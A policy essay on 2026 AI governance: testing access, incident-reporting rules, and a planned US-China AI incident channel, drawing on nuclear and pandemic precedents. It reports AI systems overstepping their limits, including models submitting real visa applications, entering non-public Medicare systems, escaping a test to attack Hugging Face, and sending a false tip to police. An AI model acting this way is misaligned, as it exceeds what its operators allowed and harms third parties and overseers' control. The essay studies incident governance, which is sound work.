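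### Did two shocks bring the G7 together?

John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, expected the summit to matter. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), written the day before the leaders met the executives, he argues that two shocks had forced all of them to reconsider their interests. Mythos had shown how vulnerable their computer systems were, and then the American government had cut off access to the best models.

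He thought a common or coordinated G7 approach was increasingly in the interests of both Washington and the companies. The companies did not want to follow eight sets of rules, and the United States could not stay ahead of China or secure its own networks without help from its friends. He also noted that G7 members had kept an average of 91% of their digital commitments from the previous summit, and that the United States had kept 84%.

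The American measure was a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Anthropic about two models. Kirton mistakenly describes it as an executive order, signed by Trump, that banned access to the country's latest and best AI. Trump had signed an executive order ten days before the letter, but it set up voluntary testing and barred nobody. The difference matters for Kirton's argument because Lutnick could withdraw the letter as soon as Anthropic made some promises, without any agreement among the G7, and he did so less than two weeks after the summit.

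The other members did respond. Canada's AI minister convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, and its prime minister signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations three days later. In Paris on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). They promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository that could hold testing tools and results.

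The governments that signed were Britain, Canada, France and Japan, along with Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, so this was not a closed group of rich allies. The United States, Germany and Italy are not on the list, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are.

The declaration gives testers little they can enforce. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Those arrangements could include a request from the US government to let American testers go first. An American company could therefore sign the declaration in Paris and still withhold a model from a foreign institute.

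Kirton was right that the shocks changed what America's allies wanted, and Washington restored AISI's early access in October after British lobbying. But by early December the United States had still not joined a common approach to testing. The G7's record of keeping promises was a poor guide, because its members could keep every promise they made at Evian about frontier AI without testing or sharing any models.

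### Using a model and testing it

The trusted-partners discussion was about using models, which is different from testing them. A bank or an agency uses Mythos to find and fix flaws in its own software. A tester needs deeper access, to learn how the model could help an attacker and how its safeguards fail. A country may get access to the model to protect its banks and still have to rely on the developer's account of the dangers.

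The European Union's experience falls between the two. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Accounts of the wait differ because they start at different points. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations, which would mean they began in the spring. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) counts three months from Anthropic's promise of access. The June directive's ban was too short to explain much of the delay. Anthropic also had to agree with Washington on its foreign partners, and this requirement may explain more because it continued after the ban.

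ENISA was testing Mythos 5's ability to find vulnerabilities, which also shows how the model might help European defenders. But selected partners had been using the model since June, so ENISA's findings could no longer lead to changes in it before release.

The White House's own partner programme left the rules unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a programme that lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can, and says membership is one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. An ally trying to join could not look up the conditions in the August testing framework, because the White House had kept it private.

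While access to American models remained uncertain, Britain strengthened its ties with other testers. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, provides for regular exchanges on models' abilities and test methods. The two governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and will send sensitive reports through Five Eyes intelligence channels where appropriate. The partnership is a closed group built around testing, but it extends a 2024 agreement and its members still depend on developers for the models.

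A month later Britain signed a similar statement with Norway. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports plans to explore joint work on model safety testing, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions joint testing only for military AI. In the statement, AISI and its counterpart AI Norway agree to share best practices on testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. It creates no legal obligations, although the Norwegian government wants to follow it with a more specific memorandum.

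Norway is not a member of the Network, so it gains a link to one of the best testing bodies. It also has something to offer, since the statement's list of possible projects begins with computing infrastructure and the ministers mention clean energy among the two countries' strengths. Norway may share some of what it learns, since it plans to make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

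| Arrangement in 2026 | Members | Use of closed models | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-partners proposal, June | Countries or companies, never settled at Evian | Its main purpose | Not included in the reported plan |
| ENISA's access, September | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5, after release | Mythos 5, after release |
| UK-Canada partnership, October | Two governments | None | Coordinated tests to be explored |
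| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies, without the US government | None | Common framework and shared results promised |
| UK-Norway statement, 12 November | Two governments | None | Best practices to be shared |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Ten governments, including the United States | None | None |

### Pax Silica: a closed group for chips and minerals

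The San Francisco Declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and energy. The State Department started Pax Silica in December 2025, four months before Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, so no 2026 incident can have led to its creation. In June 2026, eight days after Evian, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica summit, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

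Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes criticism that the initiative is non-binding, lacks focus, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada belongs to both the G7 and the Five Eyes, so its absence shows that the American list does not simply follow old alliances.

In *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*, Seth (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, defended the June restrictions on Anthropic's models as a way to keep infrastructure safe. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that in August the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories to choose between the American coalition and China's. If that report is right, membership would be a test of loyalty as well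 as a way to secure supplies.

On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of technology. None is about model testing. The State Department had announced a $250 million fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from the records it examined how much of the money Congress had provided.

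The declaration could still affect testing later. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the signatories count software and knowledge among the sensitive technologies they want to protect from improper transfer. A government that applied this definition to frontier models might treat sending one to a foreign laboratory for testing as a risk to control. For now, the declaration imposes no trade bans or treaty obligations.

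Two separate groups therefore formed within a week in November. The governments that met in Paris, without the United States, promised to work together on testing. The group that met in San Francisco, led by the United States, made no promises about testing. Only Britain and Japan signed both declarations. South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI needs, joined a group to protect that supply, but the group's declaration did not promise it access to American models. Unless it got such a promise privately, South Korea gave up a chance to bargain as Indonesia had with its virus samples.

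China objected to the San Francisco group in much the same terms that poorer countries had used against the nuclear suppliers. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group "an exclusive small circle" that was politicizing the AI supply chain. In 1978 the Soviet Union belonged to the suppliers' group, so a country that the Americans refused could not easily turn to the other superpower. In 2026, however, China is outside the American group and competes with it. A country that cannot get Mythos can download the weights of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 and test it as thoroughly as it likes without asking permission.

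## Whether an incident brings rivals to warn each other

The United States and China could warn each other when a model gets out of control, even though they are unlikely to let each other test their best models before release. A warning requires about as little from two rivals as any form of cooperation.

Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators would see a skilled intrusion from American computers and might take it for espionage or the start of an attack. If Washington told Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and identified the machines the agent had used, the bank could contain it sooner and Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. Washington could give this warning without handing over the model or letting inspectors into a laboratory. The investigators could check much of the warning against the bank's records,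 but they could not rule out that a spy agency was passing off a failed operation as an accident.

Governments still have strong reasons to keep quiet. A country that reports an accident invites blame, and other countries may stop buying its products or letting in its travellers. The report may also expose a secret. If a government warns that a model has learned to do something dangerous, it also tells its rival that this is possible.

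The developer is usually the first to know about an AI incident. A rival government gets a warning only if the developer tells its own government and that government passes it on.

### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that proposed a way to end the crisis. Two days later his government accepted a settlement in a Radio Moscow broadcast, partly to save time.

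On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August as a teleprinter link. They had already discussed better communications at disarmament talks in 1962, so the crisis probably sped up work on an existing idea. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty during the Six-Day War, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

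The hotline let the two governments warn each other, but they had no duty to do so until 1971. That year they promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than ten months after the crisis. Negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. The negotiators resolved this by leaving out underground tests and banning only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside with its own instruments. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty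 than before it.

An agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves traces that the victim can examine, much as an atmospheric nuclear test leaves fallout. A dangerous result inside a developer's laboratory is harder for outsiders to detect, like an underground test. Rivals will therefore find it easier to agree to report agents that reach the outside world than to report everything their laboratories discover.

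### SARS, COVID-19 and the duty to report

The disease later called SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. Officials in Beijing understated the number of cases until April, when the army surgeon Jiang Yanyong told journalists about the cases in military hospitals. Officials feared harm to trade and public order, and Chinese rules classified unannounced epidemics as state secrets. SARS killed 774 people and spread to more than two dozen countries.

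When SARS broke out, the international health regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members had been revising the regulations since 1995 with little progress, and they finished two years after the outbreak. The 2005 International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. Governments must always report smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new types of human flu. They must report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it may spread abroad, or it may lead other countries to restrict travel or trade.

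The WHO can also act on press reports and ask a government to confirm them, which makes hiding an outbreak less useful. But it cannot send in inspectors uninvited or punish a government that stays silent.

China was slow to share information about COVID-19. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. It asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before a Shanghai team published it on 11 January without official permission. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

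Two years later South Africa followed the regulations and reported the omicron variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain, the United States and many European countries had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that these countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. The regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions, but governments that fear an outbreak often impose them anyway, which gives the next country to find a variant a reason to delay reporting it.

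Most governments concluded from COVID-19 that the WHO needed stronger rules, but the United States decided to leave it. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed an annex on sharing virus samples and the resulting vaccines, the subject of Indonesia's earlier dispute over flu samples. The agreement could not open for signature without the annex. The United States had already left the negotiations. President Trump had ordered withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, citing its handling of the pandemic and China's influence over it, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration also rejected amendments that strengthened the health regulations.

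### Who must report an AI incident today

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Developers that signed the code of practice have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

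In the United States, the duty came from a statement. Anthropic told the government in early October 2026 that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice form but found the real one after the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

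Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force had named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force also did not define an incident.

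A statement to the press does not normally create a legal duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Companies still have good reason to comply, because the June directive showed how quickly the government can shut down a model. But Anthropic had found and reported these incidents itself, and the task force publicly called them "fraudulent" use of government systems, so another company might conclude that it is better off looking less carefully for such incidents.

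NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the definition on 16 October in voluntary guidance. According to Hoefer, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaks through the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The agencies also want reports of near misses. They exclude incidents caused mainly by an attacker manipulating the model, although the task force wants reports of those too.

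A candid report of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, would help other developers, but it may also hurt the company that wrote it by helping anyone who sues. Reports may also come late. An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so a rule requiring a report within three days of discovery would not have shortened the first two months of the delay.

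Reports from victims could fill part of this gap. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) says that in November the task force discussed having critical sectors report AI-powered cyberattacks. The government could then learn about an attack that the developer had missed or concealed. But the American law that supports sharing cyber information was due to expire in December.

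| Arrangement | Who tells whom | What they report | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models tell the AI Office | Serious incidents, mostly after harm | Binding |
| US task force statement | AI companies tell the federal government | Incidents, without a definition | Declared mandatory, with no stated penalty |
| US agencies' guidance | Developers tell three federal agencies | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary |
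| California's Senate Bill 53 | Frontier developers tell the state | Critical safety incidents, mostly after harm | Binding |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers tell Chinese authorities | Illegal content and misuse | Binding |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies tell each other | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Voluntary |

The Future of Life Institute names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as signatories to an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers flaws such as ways around safeguards, as well as attempts to steal or manipulate models and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. In late 2025 the institute could not tell how the companies were using it. The forum has no role in mandatory reporting, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident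 Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides. The slides also advise against designing information sharing so that it accidentally triggers a duty to report. Keeping sharing separate from mandatory reporting may make companies more candid with each other, but it leaves governments out.

EU law does require governments to share some information about incidents. Under the AI Act, national authorities must pass reports about high-risk systems, such as some medical software, to the Commission. That duty may matter little for now because the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. European cybersecurity law requires authorities to warn other affected member states about serious cross-border attacks, including attacks by an AI agent.

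Beyond the EU, no government appears to have a binding duty to warn another about an AI incident as such. Parties to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI are supposed to exchange useful information "as appropriate", but the convention sets no deadline and doesn't specify which events should prompt an exchange. Older treaties cover some of the harm an AI incident could cause. If a virus designed with AI caused an outbreak, governments would have to report it under the International Health Regulations. If an AI agent caused a reactor accident, the nuclear accident notification convention adopted after Chernobyl might apply. Neither would require a warning while the danger was still confined to a computer.

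In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare health programme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. No treaty required the United States to warn Australia about the incident, although the two are close allies and both belong to the Network.

### When a warning should cross a border

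If a government reported every odd result, other countries would soon ignore its warnings. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for deciding which incidents other countries need to know about. Officials work through the criteria in sequence to decide whether to escalate an incident that needs international coordination, send an alert if sharing information is enough, or discard it.

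The researchers did not apply their criteria to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the result of doing so depends heavily on judgement.

| Criterion | Question | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of incident? | Perhaps, because the EU exempts research before release |
| 3. Immediate danger | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Probably lost control, since the agents escaped |
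| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | Probably, with those at Anthropic and AISI |
| 5. Harm | Has it caused a recognized kind of harm, and is that severe or catastrophic? | Some harm, probably not severe |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Perhaps, since it affected European customers |
| 7. Permanence | Does lasting damage in one country affect others? | Unclear |
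| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that threatens other systems or countries? | Yes |

Three officials could agree on every fact and still reach three different decisions. The third criterion does not require any harm, so an official who decided that OpenAI had lost control would escalate at once. This rule copies the WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. Another official might argue that OpenAI kept control because it could have stopped the test at any time. The incident would then probably receive only an alert, under the eighth criterion. Gomez and colleagues gave an alert to a somewhat similar case, in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. A third official might apply the EU's research exemption and discard the Hugging Face attack at the second step.

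OpenAI had its first warning weeks before the breach. The eighth criterion would probably have justified an alert then, but nobody outside the company could have applied it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and argue that reporting should be mandatory because the developer can see the danger first and has the least incentive to report it.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents and would have escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Officials using the criteria assess cause first, so doubt about AI's role can end the inquiry before they consider how dangerous the weapon is. The WHO avoids this problem by requiring countries to report smallpox regardless of its source.

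The researchers ran these trials themselves, and some results depended on their judgement. They escalated a flood of sexual images made with Grok because of its combined severity, though they acknowledged that it did not reach the required level in any one category of harm. Their criticism of existing law is stronger. They found that the EU AI Act and California's law respond mostly to confirmed harm. Under the California law, as they describe it, even the theft of a model's weights counts only after it has caused death, injury or property damage, when a warning to another country may come too late.

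Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some dangers leave no trace in any one developer's records. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered several Russian propaganda campaigns that used AI, so an alert system that relied only on company reports would have missed them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing. That month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced AI models away from terrorists. The protocol concerned a shared enemy, so neither government had to admit a mistake of its own.

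The American proposal in September went further. After talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on the 20th, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) notes that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent had kept export controls on chips out of the talks and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Keeping chips out probably helped, since the two sides could discuss warnings without first settling their largest technology dispute.

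Accounts of the summit in Washington later that week seem to conflict. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says it ended without a formal AI agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that Trump and Xi agreed to create a dialogue on AI and an incident channel. Both accounts can be right if the leaders made a political promise but signed no detailed text.

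China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and said it would cover AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange planned for November. Bessent still described the channel as a plan in a speech on 10 November, covered by EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not mention those subjects.

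A week later neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what the recipient of a warning should do. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. The two governments also use different names for the technology, and the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue.

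Rivals have a poor record of using the communication channels they already have. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined. A government may refuse a call to show that it is angry, and it is most likely to be angry during an incident.

The American side may also be slow. The task force has asked Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, to design the process for companies to alert the government. He may need to decide quickly whether a report reveals too much about a model to share with China, and defence officials have reason to be cautious.

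### Wider forums with less to report

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and all 193 member states were entitled to take part. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments without their own AI industries may reasonably want the technology before warnings about it. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that.

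Ten days after the Geneva meeting, China opened its own conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization in 2025, before the 2026 incidents. China presents it as a forum for cooperation on innovation. It could receive incident reports, but the United States would probably not send them to an organization based in Shanghai, especially after leaving the WHO partly over Chinese influence.

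Scientists have found it easier to agree. In 2025 more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. It argues that competitors can share some safety work without losing an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do. The list gives officials a common technical vocabulary but doesn't commit any government to report anything.

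At the G7 in June, leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, but China was absent. The G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, includes both the United States and China, so it would be a natural place to agree on what counts as a reportable incident.

### Fear as a reason to talk and a reason to race

One reading of 2026 is that the US and Chinese governments are starting to fear the same dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a Geneva security institute, finds the same four dangers in policy documents around the world: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It recommends that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours, the period New York State chose. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier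 models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Having published this, the party will find it harder to dismiss an American warning as propaganda.

But similar national rules do not ensure that warnings pass between the United States and China. Companies complying with New York's law report incidents to the state, while Chinese companies report to Beijing. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) found that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, with mistrust and competition as the main obstacles.

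Alternatively, both governments may use the danger to justify going faster. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, saying that would help China catch up. When the task force announced its reporting rule, it likewise promised that America would lead the world in superintelligence. A Chinese official could similarly use the *Qiushi* essay to argue that China needs its own frontier models because it cannot trust foreign ones, or that other countries should join China's new organization.

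The incident channel fits both readings, which probably explains why it has got further than any other US-China proposal on frontier AI. The hotline did not slow the nuclear arms race either, and neither government had expected it to. A government that is racing still gains from hearing that an intrusion was an accident. It gains much less from letting its rival examine a model before release, so the pre-release checks Bessent hopes to discuss are a harder test of how far shared fear will lead the two governments to cooperate.

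The next steps should show which reading is closer to the truth. If the two governments appoint people to staff the channel, agree on a few incidents that always require a call, and practise with invented cases, they probably want it to work. If each keeps the right to decide which incidents count, they may use the channel to warn each other about terrorists and other people's models but not about their own accidents.

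## How far the cases show cause and effect

The planned US-China incident channel came after a summer of publicized AI failures, but the order of events does not show that the failures produced it. Saying that an incident caused a response requires a judgment about what governments would have done without it, and that judgment cannot be tested directly for past cases such as the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

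Sometimes the records come close to showing cause and effect. The IAEA's board reversed its position on binding notification rules within weeks of Chernobyl, and American senators rewrote the atomic energy bill's section on information after news of the Ottawa spy ring. In both cases the records show one position before the event and a different one soon afterwards, which is stronger evidence than most claims about AI incidents have.

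### Why famous accidents mislead

People remember accidents partly because of what followed them. Chernobyl led to treaties and is famous, while few people outside Britain have heard of the Windscale fire, which led to none. This selection bias makes accidents seem to lead to agreements more often than they do, and it can also make an irrelevant condition look important.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 accidents hurt people abroad and 50 did not. Five in each group led to an international agreement, so harm abroad made no difference. People remember all ten of those accidents. Of the accidents that led to nothing, they remember 15 of the 45 that hurt people abroad, because foreign newspapers covered them, but only 5 of the 45 that did not. Among the accidents people remember, 5 of the 20 that hurt people abroad led to an agreement, compared with 5 of the 10 others, so harm abroad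 wrongly appears to make agreement less likely.

| Invented accidents | Number | Led to agreement | True rate | Remembered | Rate among those remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm abroad | 50 | 5 | 10% | 20 | 25% |
| No harm abroad | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 10% | 30 | 33% |

In this invented world, a historian working from memory would conclude that a third of accidents lead to agreements, when the true figure is a tenth, and would also think that harm abroad halves the chance of an agreement. If governments reached agreements just as often in years without accidents, accidents would have no effect, but a historian could not learn this from a list of accidents.

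Incidents also interrupt work already under way, such as the talks on better communications before the Cuban missile crisis or the EU's timetable for enforcing its AI Act. An incident may change only the timing or wording of something governments would have done anyway. The best evidence of a larger effect is a departure from what governments had already planned.

One incident can also contribute to opposite responses, as the Mythos disclosure and the Exxon Valdez spill both did. An incident's effect on cooperation between governments therefore has to be judged separately for each proposal.

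The AI cases of 2026 also happened within months of each other, mostly involved the same two companies, and drew responses from the same American administration. Its five decisions are therefore weaker evidence than decisions by five different governments would be.

### Grok: nearly everyone objected, and governments still acted separately

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave all users of its chatbot Grok tools to generate and edit images. People used them to digitally undress real women and children in photographs, and many of the pictures appeared on Musk's social network, X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced more than three million sexualized images in under two weeks. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that over 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

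Governments reacted within days, each under its own laws. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) gives most of the dates. India demanded a compliance report from X on 3 January. The European Commission told X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok, and opened formal proceedings on 26 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia restricted it the next day. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, began a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing inquiry on 15 January. Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the "undressing" images, and Australia asked for information about safeguards. California's attorney general opened an investigation, but no US federal regulator had acted by mid-January.

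Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls the Grok incident "an easy case", because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression. The article argues that if governments could not act together here, they will do worse when they disagree about the harm. It attributes this failure to missing infrastructure rather than a lack of political will. It proposes a rapid response network of national AI institutes, including China's, that would exchange data within 24 to 48 hours of a cross-border harm. Governments would also sign agreements obliging them to respond within their domestic powers.

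Faster exchange of data would probably have changed little, because the images were public and regulators knew about them almost immediately. Political will was also a larger problem than the article acknowledges. Lawfare reports that the US State Department threatened Britain over its response, saying that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech". A network that included the United States would have had a member opposed to what the others were doing. The obligation to respond addresses this better than data exchange does, but only if the United States accepts it.

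Governments took some joint action. In February, 61 privacy authorities issued a statement that such images violate privacy law and promised to share information where their laws allow. The statement created no means of enforcement, and the United States has no federal privacy regulator that could have signed it (Jahangir, 2026, *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes*). Several countries had earlier pursued the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI. The privacy lawyer Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna concluded from those cases that enforcement is "virtually impossible" without help from authorities in the company's own country.

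The EU banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). EU members already had a common legislature, so they could turn their disapproval into a common rule within a year.

Clara Riedenstein drew a more hopeful lesson from January, writing for CEPA that governments working in parallel forced xAI to back down quickly, where a single government would have struggled. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. So many governments had acted by then that nobody can say which mattered most. Andrews, in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*, notes that the change came shortly after California opened its investigation. Malaysia offers clearer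 evidence, because it restored access only after X had added safeguards.

Sources disagree about how much the company changed its conduct. According to Just Security, it restricted the images only where they were illegal. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting explicit pictures. Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Virginia alleges that X's statements in January were misleading because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the company says it acted promptly to tighten its protections. Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on its investigation in October. In December, Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital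 Services Act* that the outcome of the Commission's case could shape the Act's future.

Governments pressing in parallel got a fast announcement but only a partial change. The pressure worked as well as it did because anyone could type a request into Grok and see the result. Most governments cannot use the same method on an unreleased model, because they have no way to see what it does.

### Would a warning shot change much?

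People who worry about advanced AI sometimes hope for a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens governments into regulating before a much worse one. Chesterman (2026) gives the historical case for this hope in *Architecture Without an Architect*, arguing that major change in global institutions "requires crisis" and noting that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He also mentions the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a case of swift action, and climate change as one where scientific agreement has not been enough.

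Chesterman starts from institutions and looks back for crises, so his list leaves out crises that produced no institution. Even if every important institution had followed a disaster, most disasters might still produce none. The delay between a crisis and an institution can also be long. He traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but governments founded it twelve years later, after an American plan for international control had failed.

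Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, took the opposite view in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had advised people concerned about AI to treat pandemic policy as practice. He argued that if, after a pandemic that killed millions, they could not get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, they should not expect coordination on AI.

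His argument depends on the pandemic case being easier than the AI case. A small number of researchers wanted to do the virus work, often with public money, while companies with enormous commercial interests want AI to advance quickly. Yet by 2022 there was no global ban on the virus work, and the American government was still funding it. A reader added that Congress had cut $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a larger bill.

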